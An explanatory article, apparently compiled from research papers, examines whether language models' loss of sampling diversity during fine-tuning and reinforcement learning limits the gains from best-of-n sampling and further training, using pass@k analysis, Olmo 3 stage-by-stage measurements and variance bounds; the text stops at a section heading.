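# Does a language model's sampling diversity limit how much test-time scaling and reinforcement learning can improve it?

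## What does it mean for a model to be diverse, and to gain from sampling or training?

A language model's sampling diversity is the variety among its answers when it receives the same prompt many times. Two common ways of improving a model after its initial training use those answers. In test-time scaling, developers or users use more computation when the model answers, for example by drawing a hundred answers and choosing among them. In reinforcement learning, developers have the model attempt many problems, score its attempts, and adjust it to make high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers have found that much of the training that makes models accurate also makes their answers alike, and some argue that this limits how much either method can improve them afterwards.

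The question matters because post-training, which covers everything after the initial text-prediction stage, including reinforcement learning, uses a lot of computation. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training grows from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026 (reproduced in Lambert, 2026, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*).

### Sampling and temperature

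A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. Two runs on the same prompt can draw different tokens at any step, and everything after that may differ.

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each token is drawn. Suppose a model has written "18 × 25 =" and gives 80% to 450 and 20% to 440. Temperature 1 leaves those probabilities unchanged, temperature 2 flattens them to about 67% and 33%, and temperature 0.5 sharpens them to about 94% and 6%. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) explains that at temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so repeated runs give the same text. Flattening makes unlikely tokens more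 probable whether they are good or bad. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) cites earlier work in which even temperature 1 could produce degenerate text, because sampling occasionally picks a very unlikely token. A model's diversity therefore depends partly on the temperature, and we can learn little about two models by comparing them at different temperatures.

### The order of training, and the trouble with "base model"

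Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the result a "base model". Mid-training continues this task on a smaller, more specialised mix of data, often heavy in mathematics and code, though *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out that "mid-training" has no standard definition. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model on example answers written by people or other models. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), usually the last stage, trains the model on its own answers, which are scored automatically, for example by comparing them with a known result or running unit tests.

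Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers released the checkpoints from every stage. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mid-training on 100 billion, and training on another 50 or 100 billion so that the model could handle long documents. To make the reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, they applied SFT, then direct preference optimization (training on pairs of better and worse answers), then RLVR. For another version, RL-Zero, they ran reinforcement learning directly on the base model. Other developers order the stages differently. Lambert lists the Chinese model GLM-5 as having SFT followed by three rounds of reinforcement learning, and *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) reports reinforcement learning on checkpoints from before the end of pretraining.

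The term "base model" no longer refers to a fixed starting point, partly because papers define it differently. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating base models for reasoning, counts mid-training as a sub-stage of pretraining, so its base models have already been mid-trained. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) uses the term for the model before mid-training.

The larger problem is that the data used before post-training can now include instruction data and "thinking traces", which are worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put both into Olmo 3's mid-training. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on the 7-billion-parameter version before any post-training. It solved 0.1% of MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, after pretraining alone, 35.7% after mid-training, and 51.2% after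 the long-document stage. During mid-training, the word "wait", which reasoning models often write before rechecking a step, rose from 0.04 to 4.03 occurrences per thousand tokens.

Base models from other developers vary just as widely. Kou and colleagues found "wait" often in the base models of MiMo, SmolLM3 and all four Qwen3.5 models they tested, and almost never in Qwen2.5 base models. According to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), reasoning data made up 64% of Solar Open's mid-training mix. *It's All Training* (2026) puts reasoning traces in even earlier, in the pretraining corpus. Lambert doubts that a "true base model" with minimal step-by-step reasoning still exists, in public or inside labs. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) comes closest to a counterexample. The model's developers kept model-generated text out of pretraining and began reinforcement learning before the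 model had been trained on any reasoning traces.

A finding about "reinforcement learning from the base model" may concern a model trained on no worked reasoning or on a great deal of it. *Starting model* is a safer term for whichever model repeated sampling or reinforcement learning begins from, fine-tuned or not. *Pretrained model* can then refer only to a model trained just to predict text, including any mid-training.

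### Pass rates, selection and one training update

Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem in one sample out of five, its pass@1 on that problem is 20%. Two independent samples both fail 64% of the time (80% of 80%), so its pass@2 is 36%. A model's coverage is the share of problems in a set that it solves at least once. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct's coverage of the software issues in the benchmark SWE-bench Lite rose from 15.9% with one attempt per issue to 56% with 250.

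High coverage helps a user only if something can recognise the right answer. Best-of-n selection uses a verifier, which may be a test suite, a proof checker or a trained scoring model. If four answers score 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3, the user gets the one that scored 0.9, which may still be wrong if the scorer is poor. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, needs no verifier because it picks the most common final answer, so five samples that end in 450, 440, 450, 450 and 350 yield 450.

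Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. A common RLVR algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers, or rollouts, to each problem. It then calculates each rollout's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the rollout's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation (Fu, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *The Illusion of Diversity*). If four rollouts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The update then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct rollout and lowers it for those in the others. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives this rule for the whole class of algorithms. Some versions add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from a reference copy,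 although Lambert notes that many reasoning recipes have dropped it.

If all four rollouts fail, or all four succeed, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem. It learns only when the group has at least one success and one failure.

### Four things that "diverse" can mean

Researchers use the word for varied wording, for varied meaning or method, for varied final answers, and for a statistical quantity called policy entropy. A model can have one of these and lack another. Here are three imaginary models, each answering 18 × 25 three times:

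| Model | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ten 25s are 250, eight more make 200, so 450. | Split 18 into 10 and 8: 250 + 200 = 450. | 25 × 10 is 250. Add 25 × 8, or 200. Total 450. |
| B | 20 × 25 − 2 × 25 = 450 | 9 × 50 = 450 | 10 × 25 + 8 × 25 = 450 |
| C | 10 × 25 + 8 × 25 = 450 | 10 × 25 + 8 × 25 = 440 | 10 × 25 + 8 × 25 = 350 |

Model A varies only its wording. Model B uses three methods but writes them all in the same terse notation and reaches the same final answer. Model C uses one method and reaches three different final answers, two of them wrong.

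Policy entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over its next token, usually averaged along the answer. Suppose every answer is twenty tokens long. If model A always uses the same method but has two equally likely wordings at ten of those positions, its entropy averages 0.5 bits per token. If model B chooses among three equally likely methods at the first token and then follows a fixed script, its entropy averages 0.08 bits per token. Model A's entropy is about six times higher, even though it has only one method. To avoid this problem, some researchers group paraphrases before computing the entropy, which *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) describes as semantic entropy.

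Real models' outputs can also vary in wording without varying as much in substance. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares Olmo 3 Think with its base model on creative-writing prompts. The index of varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Olmo 3 Think, while the index of varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. In mathematics, *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats two correct solutions as different approaches if they use different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently, or take a different viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry. In one of its examples, two solutions both used the discriminant of a quadratic and differed only in the algebra around it. Standard measures rated that pair as more diverse than a pair with different approaches and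 similar notation.

Which kind of diversity matters depends on how the samples are used. The difference between models A and B doesn't affect a majority vote or a GRPO reward that checks only the final answer. Varied methods can still help on a harder problem, because they give a model several chances that one will work, while a model with one method may fail the same way every time. Model C's variety is mostly error, which illustrates Fu and colleagues' objection to entropy as a target. Wrong solutions vastly outnumber right ones, so raising entropy tends to spread probability over mistakes. Still, only model C has anything to gain here, because a verifier could pick out its one correct answer, while A and B were already right.

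### The claim, and three readings of "limits"

The claim about test-time scaling is that, of two starting models equally accurate on single answers, the one whose samples are more alike should gain less from extra samples, because its later attempts mostly repeat its earlier ones. The claim about reinforcement learning is that a starting model with similar rollouts should improve less from further training, because training can only reinforce answers that the model actually samples. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) argue for both claims in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*. Either claim can hold for a model without the other, since repeated sampling leaves the model unchanged, while reinforcement learning alters the distribution it samples from.

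Saying that diversity "limits" improvement can mean that a less diverse model gains less, that it ends up worse, or that there is a ceiling it cannot pass. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

A model can gain little from sampling and still reach a high final accuracy if it already answers most problems correctly on the first try. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic, Karouzos and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 base model answered 56% of problems correctly on a single attempt and Olmo 3 Think answered 93%. Given sixteen samples, both solved between 94% and 97% at least once. The base model therefore gained about forty points from sampling and Think gained at most four, though they ended at about the same level. A model that starts at 95% can gain at most five points, however diverse it is. Comparisons of gain are therefore informative mainly when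 the models start at the same accuracy, or when researchers express the gain as a share of the errors left after one attempt.

The less diverse model can also perform better. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) compares a 3-billion-parameter base model with its instruction-tuned version by sorting each model's answers to a prompt into groups of similar answers. For the typical prompt, the largest group held 38% of the base model's answers and 97% of the tuned model's. Yet voting over the base model's samples gave worse results than a single sample from the tuned model. Instruction tuning changes much besides diversity, so this comparison, like most between a model and its fine-tuned version, doesn't isolate the effect of diversity.

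A ceiling is a stronger kind of limit. *Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on reinforcement learning at the trillion-parameter scale, calls a model's pretrained knowledge "a rigid upper bound" on what such training can reach. Repeated sampling has no such bound in principle. Brown and colleagues observe that a model that gives every sequence some probability, however small, will solve every problem with unlimited samples. But the number of samples is limited in practice, and when they drew 10,000 per problem from each of the eight Pythia models, an older open family, none of the models solved a single problem in the programming benchmark CodeContests.

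Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes asking whether correct solutions turn up within a feasible sampling budget, since a finite number of samples isn't enough to distinguish a zero probability from a tiny one. In reinforcement learning, that budget is small. Fu and colleagues used groups of eight rollouts. A solution that the model finds once in five attempts would appear in about five of every six such groups. One found once in 100,000 attempts would appear in about one group in 12,500, which is effectively never for most training runs.

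A real ceiling may have nothing to do with diversity. A model may fail to sample a solution because its training data never contained the necessary mathematics, which is the case *Ring-Zero* describes. It may also fail because later training concentrated its probability on other answers, so that it no longer samples a solution it used to find. Lost diversity explains the failure only in the second case.

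## How do language models lose diversity in training?

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021), the paper that introduced GSM8K, was an early report of the problem. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on the benchmark's 7,500 training problems for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. On the test problems, the accuracy of a single answer at temperature 0 rose almost throughout, but the share of problems solved at least once in 100 answers at temperature 0.7 peaked within the first few epochs and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues needed varied samples for best-of-n selection from 100 answers per problem, so they stopped fine-tuning the answering model after two epochs.

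Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@10 if it makes the model better at some problems and worse at others. For example, if a model solves each of two problems half the time, its pass@1 is 50%, and ten attempts at each will almost certainly solve both. If further training makes it solve the first problem every time but the second only one time in ten, pass@1 rises to 55%. Pass@10 drops to about 83%, because ten attempts at the second problem now all fail about a third of the time. Dang and colleagues found this pattern in their own fine-tuned models, where average accuracy improved but error rates came to vary more from problem to problem.

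### Counting the different answers

Pass@k is only indirect evidence about diversity, so Dang and colleagues also measured how much the answers varied. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, on 30,000 rephrased maths problems for ten epochs. At successive checkpoints, they sampled 100 solutions to each GSM8K test problem and computed the share of distinct final answers, the share of distinct sequences of arithmetic operations, and how similar the solutions were in meaning. They measured similarity of meaning with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers.

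The model's outputs became less varied on all three measures during training, until it put most of its probability on a single line of reasoning for each problem. Greater accuracy alone would reduce the number of different final answers, since each GSM8K problem has one right answer. The drop in the variety of operations is stronger evidence of lost diversity, because there are usually several ways to reach the right answer and the model increasingly used the same one.

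Both teams blame overconfidence. SFT adjusts the model to reduce a loss. For each token of an example answer, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives that token. The loss is 0.69 at a probability of 50%, 0.11 at 90%, and 0.01 at 99%. It never quite reaches zero, so training can always reduce it further by making the model more confident. For a simple linear classifier whose two classes are perfectly separable, the standard training procedure provably drives the probabilities to 0 and 1. Dang and colleagues suggest by analogy, without proof, that something similar happens in large reasoning models.

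Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, propose two further causes. A model that trains on a small dataset tends to fit the most common patterns and neglect the rare ones, and it may also forget some of the variety it learned in pretraining. They report that outputs became less diverse after SFT across several model families. Three of the models they tested had only been pretrained before SFT, so earlier post-training can't explain the loss of diversity in those models.

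The effect isn't always strong enough to lower pass@k. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 114,000 questions with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and tested it on competition mathematics. The fine-tuned model's answers still became more alike. But pass@1 rose at a steady rate, and pass@16 and pass@32 also kept rising, though more slowly than before. Presumably the model learned to solve new problems fast enough to make up for the lost variety.

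### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues set out to find which training stage does the damage. They compared 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, which ranged from arithmetic and programming to summaries, stories and questions on contested topics. They drew 16 answers to each prompt at temperature 0.6. The checkpoints were:

- the pretrained model;
- Think after SFT, after direct preference optimization (DPO) and after reinforcement learning;
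- the same three stages of Instruct, which answers without writing out its reasoning first;
- six RL-Zero models, which had reinforcement learning only.

They measured diversity in four ways:

| Measure | How it works | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| EAD | Counts different sequences of one to five tokens, relative to the number expected by chance in texts of that length | Higher means more varied wording |
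| SBERT distance | Averages the distance between the embeddings of every pair of answers | 0 means the same meaning; near 1 means very different meanings |
| NLI diversity | A classifier judges whether one answer implies or contradicts another | 0 means the answers imply each other; above 1 means they tend to conflict |
| Vendi score | Turns the similarities between embeddings into an effective number of different answers | 1 means all alike; 16 means all different |

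They removed the visible reasoning before measuring anything, so the scores describe the final responses and not the thinking that led to them.

Average diversity on the embedding measure fell from 0.32 in the pretrained model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. On the Vendi score, sixteen answers from the pretrained model were equivalent to about 3.4 distinct answers, while sixteen from either finished model were equivalent to about 1.8. The next table breaks down the embedding result by stage, with each figure given as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

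| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

The choice of temperature slightly understates these losses, since the pretrained model scores about 14% higher at its recommended temperature of 1.0.

Instruct's SFT stage started from Think after SFT rather than from the pretrained model. It raised diversity from 38% of the pretrained level to 62%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the increase to the data. Think's SFT examples were about 2.3 million reasoning traces from only two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's 2.2 million examples left out the reasoning traces and came from more sources, including several generations of GPT models. A model that imitates two similar teachers could plausibly end up with a narrow range of outputs.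 The data is therefore a likely cause, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because the datasets differ in other ways too and, as Karouzos and colleagues concede, retraining an already collapsed model may account for part of the recovery.

The effects of the later stages also depended on the earlier ones. DPO removed 23 points of diversity from Instruct but only 4 from Think. Karouzos and colleagues explain that once a model's answers are all alike, the better and worse answers in DPO's pairs differ too little to change the model much. Reinforcement learning used the same method in both versions, but it slightly raised diversity in Think and lowered it in Instruct. On GSM8K, it lowered Instruct's diversity by 37 points.

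There are theoretical reasons to expect reinforcement learning to concentrate probability, and RL-Zero's 93% is only weak evidence that it preserves diversity. Most of these runs barely changed the model's accuracy in the same tests, and a model that has changed little will keep its diversity. On GSM8K they scored between 50% and 61%, against 56% for the pretrained model. One longer run on programming is better evidence, because it raised pass@1 on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, from 1.6% to 66.5%, and the programs still varied about as much as before (0.44 on the embedding measure, against 0.41).

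Another possibility is that the reasoning format itself makes Think's answers alike, because a model that works through a problem first may reach the same conclusion each time. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues gave the Think models an empty reasoning section, so they answered immediately. On GSM8K, diversity stayed at 0.05 while accuracy fell by 18 points. On most other tasks, diversity changed little or fell further. They conclude that the collapse is in the model's weights and that suppressing the reasoning never restores diversity.

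Their scores for summaries don't fit that conclusion. Without reasoning, diversity roughly doubled, from 0.09 to 0.22 on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and from 0.16 to 0.32 on Reddit posts. But quality dropped sharply, and on the news articles the share of Think's summaries that a judge model preferred to the reference summary fell from 98% to 50%. Much of the regained variety may therefore consist of bad summaries. The format may also matter more in some tasks than in others. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026), a study of fine-tuning on board games, reports that diversity fell especially sharply when the model reasoned before it moved.

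### Fewer mistakes or fewer alternatives

Diversity can fall because a model makes fewer mistakes. If a model goes from twelve right answers and four different wrong ones to sixteen right ones, its answers become more alike. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from a loss of diversity among correct answers by computing embedding diversity both over all sixteen answers and over the correct ones alone.

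On GSM8K, for example, diversity over all answers fell from 0.172 in the pretrained model to 0.051 in the finished Think model, a drop of 0.121. Among correct answers it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, a drop of 0.085. About 70% of the overall drop therefore remains after we leave out the wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues give these shares for the different tasks:

| Task | Share of the lost diversity that is narrowing among correct answers |
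|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable requirements) | 83% |
| Mathematics (GSM8K, algebra and geometry) | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval | under 10% |

Shares calculated from the finished Think model's own scores are higher than these, including about 65% on MBPP, so the table is more reliable for ranking tasks than for exact figures. The HumanEval figure is the least reliable because the pretrained model solved only 14% of those tasks at least once in sixteen attempts. Its score for correct answers is therefore based on a few tasks, probably the easiest. Embeddings can also miss differences between programs. When Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of correct MBPP programs, the average distance between them fell from 0.93 to 0.59, where 1 means two programs share no structure.

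Only the loss of variety among correct answers is clearly harmful. Users lose nothing when a model stops making mistakes on problems it now gets right. But varied attempts can still help on problems the model fails, which is where extra samples would be most useful. The correct-only score can't measure a loss of variety on those problems because it needs at least two correct answers to compare.

### Why some tests find no collapse

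Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tried to replicate the collapse that Dang and colleagues described and found no consistent sign of it. They compared three models that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning with their shared starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on problems from the AIME and AMC, two American mathematics competitions. Gains in pass@1 generally came with gains in pass@5 and pass@10. The pass@10 of s1.1-7B, a model trained by SFT, was also 10 to 13 points higher than its starting model's.

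In Hochlehnert and colleagues' results, pass@10 fell in two of the nine comparisons involving reinforcement learning, and pass@1 rose in both. On the 2024 AIME, for instance, the model II-Thought gained 2.5 points at pass@1 and lost 3.6 at pass@10. These results contradict their claim that pass@k fell only where pass@1 fell too, a pattern that would suggest the model got worse overall rather than lost diversity. But the drops are weak evidence of a collapse in diversity, because each test has only 30 or 40 problems and a single problem is worth about three points.

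The choice of starting model also made a collapse hard to find, because DeepSeek had already fine-tuned that model on answers from a single teacher, DeepSeek-R1. Olmo 3 Think lost most of its diversity at a similar stage, so reinforcement learning may have had little diversity left to remove from the starting model. The result for s1.1-7B has a different explanation. It learned from the reasoning traces of a much stronger model, so its coverage could rise even if its answers were becoming more alike, as happened in Dang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model.

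More fundamentally, Hochlehnert and colleagues inferred diversity from pass@k without measuring it. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) show in *What pass@k Cannot Measure* that pass@k can miss changes in diversity. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on grade-school problems using either GRPO or fine-tuning on the shortest of the model's own correct answers, with three random seeds for each method. Across 32 samples per test problem, GRPO reduced the number of different final answers by 1.3, while fine-tuning increased it by about 0.6. Yet pass@32 was about 97% after either method.

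Much of that gap in final answers reflects accuracy, since the GRPO model was right 63% of the time and the fine-tuned model 57%. But Rath and colleagues found that even among correct solutions, the GRPO model's wording was 15% less varied. Pass@k doesn't measure this difference, because for any one problem it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the model's pass@1. Two models that solve a problem equally often therefore have the same pass@k, even if one has ten ways of solving it and the other has one.

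It is unclear whether reinforcement learning lowers or raises diversity. GRPO lowered policy entropy in this experiment, but Rath and colleagues cite another team that found entropy rose in two larger models, both already trained on reasoning traces. The small recovery in Olmo 3 Think, which had also trained on such traces, is consistent with that rise.

### When fine-tuning restores diversity

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) found in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that more SFT can make a model's answers more varied, which suggests that SFT does not inherently narrow models. They prompted four small instruction-tuned models to answer questions from three large opinion surveys as a member of a given demographic group. They calculated how often two of a model's answers to the same question would match, and divided this by how often two real respondents from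 that group matched. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as people are, and a ratio of 2 means it has half as many effective choices.

Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 survey answers or more, all four were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. Fine-tuning on smaller datasets could move a model away from the human level. Qwen3.5-2B began close to it, rose to a ratio of 2.2 on one survey, and came back down with more data. The researchers repeated the experiment with programming problems, where two models started out more varied than human programmers and two less varied. Fine-tuning on human programs moved all four towards the human level.

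With enough examples from a source, SFT brings the model's probabilities close to the source's. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the difference between the model's matching rate and the source's can't exceed the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. If the divergence is 0.01, the rates differ by at most 0.1.

With few training examples the fit is noisy, and noise tends to make a model's answers too similar to each other. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, so that two people give the same answer 50% of the time. If a model learns a 70–30 split instead, in either direction, two of its samples match 58% of the time. Even if these errors cancel out across many training runs, each model is still less varied than the people it imitates. A model that starts with its probability spread too widely can instead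 end up too varied, so the theory doesn't predict a fixed direction.

These results are compatible with the collapse on GSM8K. A survey contains many people's answers to each question, so a model can learn how they vary. GSM8K's training set has only one written solution for each problem, and Cobbe and colleagues trained on it for up to 100 epochs. Their model soon became worse at predicting the solutions to test problems, even as its accuracy rose. It was moving away from the distribution of human solutions, so the bound does not rule out a collapse in diversity. Olmo 3 Think may have had a different problem, since even a faithful copy of examples from two similar teachers will be narrow.

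*When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, the board-game study, tested the role of data more directly. Ordinary SFT often reduced the model's entropy more than its gain in accuracy required. A model trained on several optimal moves for each position kept more of its variety and performed about as well. It still lost some variety, so narrow examples are probably not the only cause.

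## Why would best-of-n selection depend on diversity?

Best-of-n selection can return a correct answer only if at least one of its n samples is correct. If the verifier never makes a mistake, one correct sample is enough, so the success rate equals pass@n.

If a model answers a problem correctly with probability p, k independent samples all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A benchmark's pass@k averages this over its problems.

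That average depends on more than the model's average accuracy. These three imaginary models are all right 50% of the time on a single attempt:

| Model | p on each problem | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.5 on every problem | 0.996 |
| Uneven | 0.9 on half, 0.1 on the other half | 0.785 |
| All-or-nothing | 1 on half, 0 on the other half | 0.5 |

The all-or-nothing model gains nothing from extra samples, because it always solves one half of the problems and never solves the other. The uneven model does worse than the even one because lowering p reduces pass@8 more than raising p by the same amount increases it. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 adds less than half a point to a problem's pass@8, while lowering it to 0.1 takes away 43 points.

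The formula contains only p, so variety of wording or method helps only if it changes p on some problems. According to Dang and colleagues, a model that has lost diversity puts most of its probability on one answer to each problem, so p is close to 1 if that answer is right and close to 0 if it is wrong. That would account for the increasingly uneven error rates of their fine-tuned models.

If we score each sample 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, the variance among samples for one problem is p(1 − p). The average of this variance over problems, plus the variance of p between problems, equals m(1 − m), where m is the mean accuracy. With m = 0.5, the total is 0.25. In the even model, all of the variance is within problems. In the uneven model, 0.09 is within problems and 0.16 is between them, and in the all-or-nothing model, all of it is between problems. At a fixed accuracy, a wider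 spread of p across problems therefore means less variation among the attempts at each one, and GRPO needs that variation too.

A wide spread doesn't prove that a model has lost diversity, since some problems are harder than others. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard for it, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Those 44 may be beyond it, or it may keep making the same mistake on them, and the success rates alone don't show which.

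### Varying the attempts

A user can also change p by varying the prompt between attempts. With one wording of the prompt, a model might always solve the first half of a benchmark and never the second, and with another wording it might do the reverse. Either wording alone would give the all-or-nothing model, with a pass@8 of 0.5. Choosing a wording at random for each attempt would make p equal to 0.5 on every problem, which raises pass@8 to 0.996 but leaves average accuracy at 0.5.

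Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*. Their proof assumes that the prompt variations change the chance of failure on a given problem, and that each variation, used alone, works about as well as the original prompt across the whole set of problems. Varying the prompt then removes a growing share of the failures that extra samples could eventually fix, and it never increases the share of problems that stay unsolved however many samples are drawn.

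Many kinds of variety don't meet the second condition. When Wang and colleagues added different ideas to prompts for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, ideas about the question helped most. Unrelated ideas, such as flavours for baking recipes, didn't help, and neither did repeating the question word for word.

Drawing some of the samples from a second model works in the same way, but it helps only if the second model is better on the problems that the first still fails. Models often fail on the same problems. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B on individual MATH problems. Mixing the two added 1.6 points, compared with about 5 if their failures had been independent.

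### A bound from the mean and the variance

Dang and colleagues turn the pattern in the three cases into an inequality. For k of at least 2,

E[pass@k] ≤ 1 − ((mean error)² + Var(p))^(k/2),

where the mean error is the average of 1 − p and Var(p) is the variance of p across problems. The proof takes two lines:

1. Raising a positive number to the power k/2 is a convex function, so by Jensen's inequality E[(1 − p)^k] ≥ (E[(1 − p)²])^(k/2).
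2. The mean of a square equals the square of the mean plus the variance, so E[(1 − p)²] = (mean error)² + Var(p).

They call the mean error "bias". Their fine-tuning lowered the bias and raised the variance, while sampling at a high temperature did the opposite.

In the three cases, the bound gives:

| Model | Var(p) | Bound on pass@8 | True pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
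| Uneven | 0.16 | 0.972 | 0.785 |
| All-or-nothing | 0.25 | 0.9375 | 0.5 |

The bound correctly falls as the variance of p rises, but it is far too high when p varies a lot. It is exact at k = 2 and generally gets looser as k grows. Dang and colleagues write that the rise in variance "directly explains" the fall in pass@k they observed. The inequality doesn't establish this by itself, because the bound can fall without lowering the pass@k of a model that was already well below it.

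Two models with the same mean and variance can also perform very differently with many samples. Suppose a fourth model has a p of 0 on 32% of problems, 0.5 on 36%, and 1 on the other 32%. Its mean and variance match the uneven model's. With 100 samples per problem, the uneven model solves nearly every problem, but the fourth model can't get past 68%. With that many samples, the share of problems solved depends on how many have a p at or near zero.

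### Repeated-sampling curves

That low end also explains a well-known 2024 result. Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from various models and found that coverage usually kept rising. Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of CodeContests problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. For most models and tasks, the logarithm of coverage roughly followed a power law in the number of samples k, so coverage was about exp(a·k^b), with a and b fitted to each curve. The fit was poor in some cases, most obviously on formal proofs.

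Under a power law, each halving of the failure rate requires multiplying the number of samples by the same factor. If the failure rate falls as 1/√k, for example, that factor is four.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, point out that this is puzzling, because the failure rate on any single problem is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power law. They confirmed that individual problems behave this way and found that the average failure rate falls more slowly because of the hardest problems.

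A simple example is a model whose p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems. Its mean accuracy is again 0.5, but its average failure rate after k samples is 1/(k + 1), which is 11% after eight samples and 1% after 99. A model with p = 0.5 on every problem would almost never fail 99 times in a row. The first model's failure rate also falls exponentially on each problem, but the easy problems soon stop contributing failures, so the average comes to depend on the few problems where p is tiny. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that a power law appears when the distribution of p follows a power law near zero and, under mild assumptions, only then.

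We can't infer a model's diversity from such a curve, because a large number of problems with very low p will flatten it, whatever made p low.

### When answers have scores

Many tasks have no single right answer, so the verifier gives each sample a score. If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution, the expected best score among n samples exceeds the mean by the standard deviation times a factor that depends only on n. The factor is 1.03 for four samples, 1.77 for sixteen and 2.51 for a hundred. For large n it grows very slowly, roughly as √(2 ln n).

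A model with a worse average can therefore win if its scores vary more:

| Samples | Mean 1, spread 0.3 | Mean 0, spread 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.53 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 1.75 | 2.51 |

The more varied model overtakes the other at nine samples, so which one is better depends on how many samples the user will draw. Li, Qian and Mou (2026) object in *What should post-training optimize?* that standard post-training does not account for that number. It raises the average score of a single response, so it would favour the less varied model even for users who always draw sixteen samples.

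Best-of-n benefits only from variation among the highest scores. If a model starts to write gibberish one time in ten, its scores become more spread out, but the gibberish only wastes a tenth of the samples. Li and colleagues therefore assume a normal shape only for the upper tail of the scores, and show that the expected best of n is then close to the tail's average score plus a multiple of its spread. This assumption also has limits. On a scale with a maximum score, for instance, the more varied model's advantage must eventually stop growing.

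### Coverage as a property of the model

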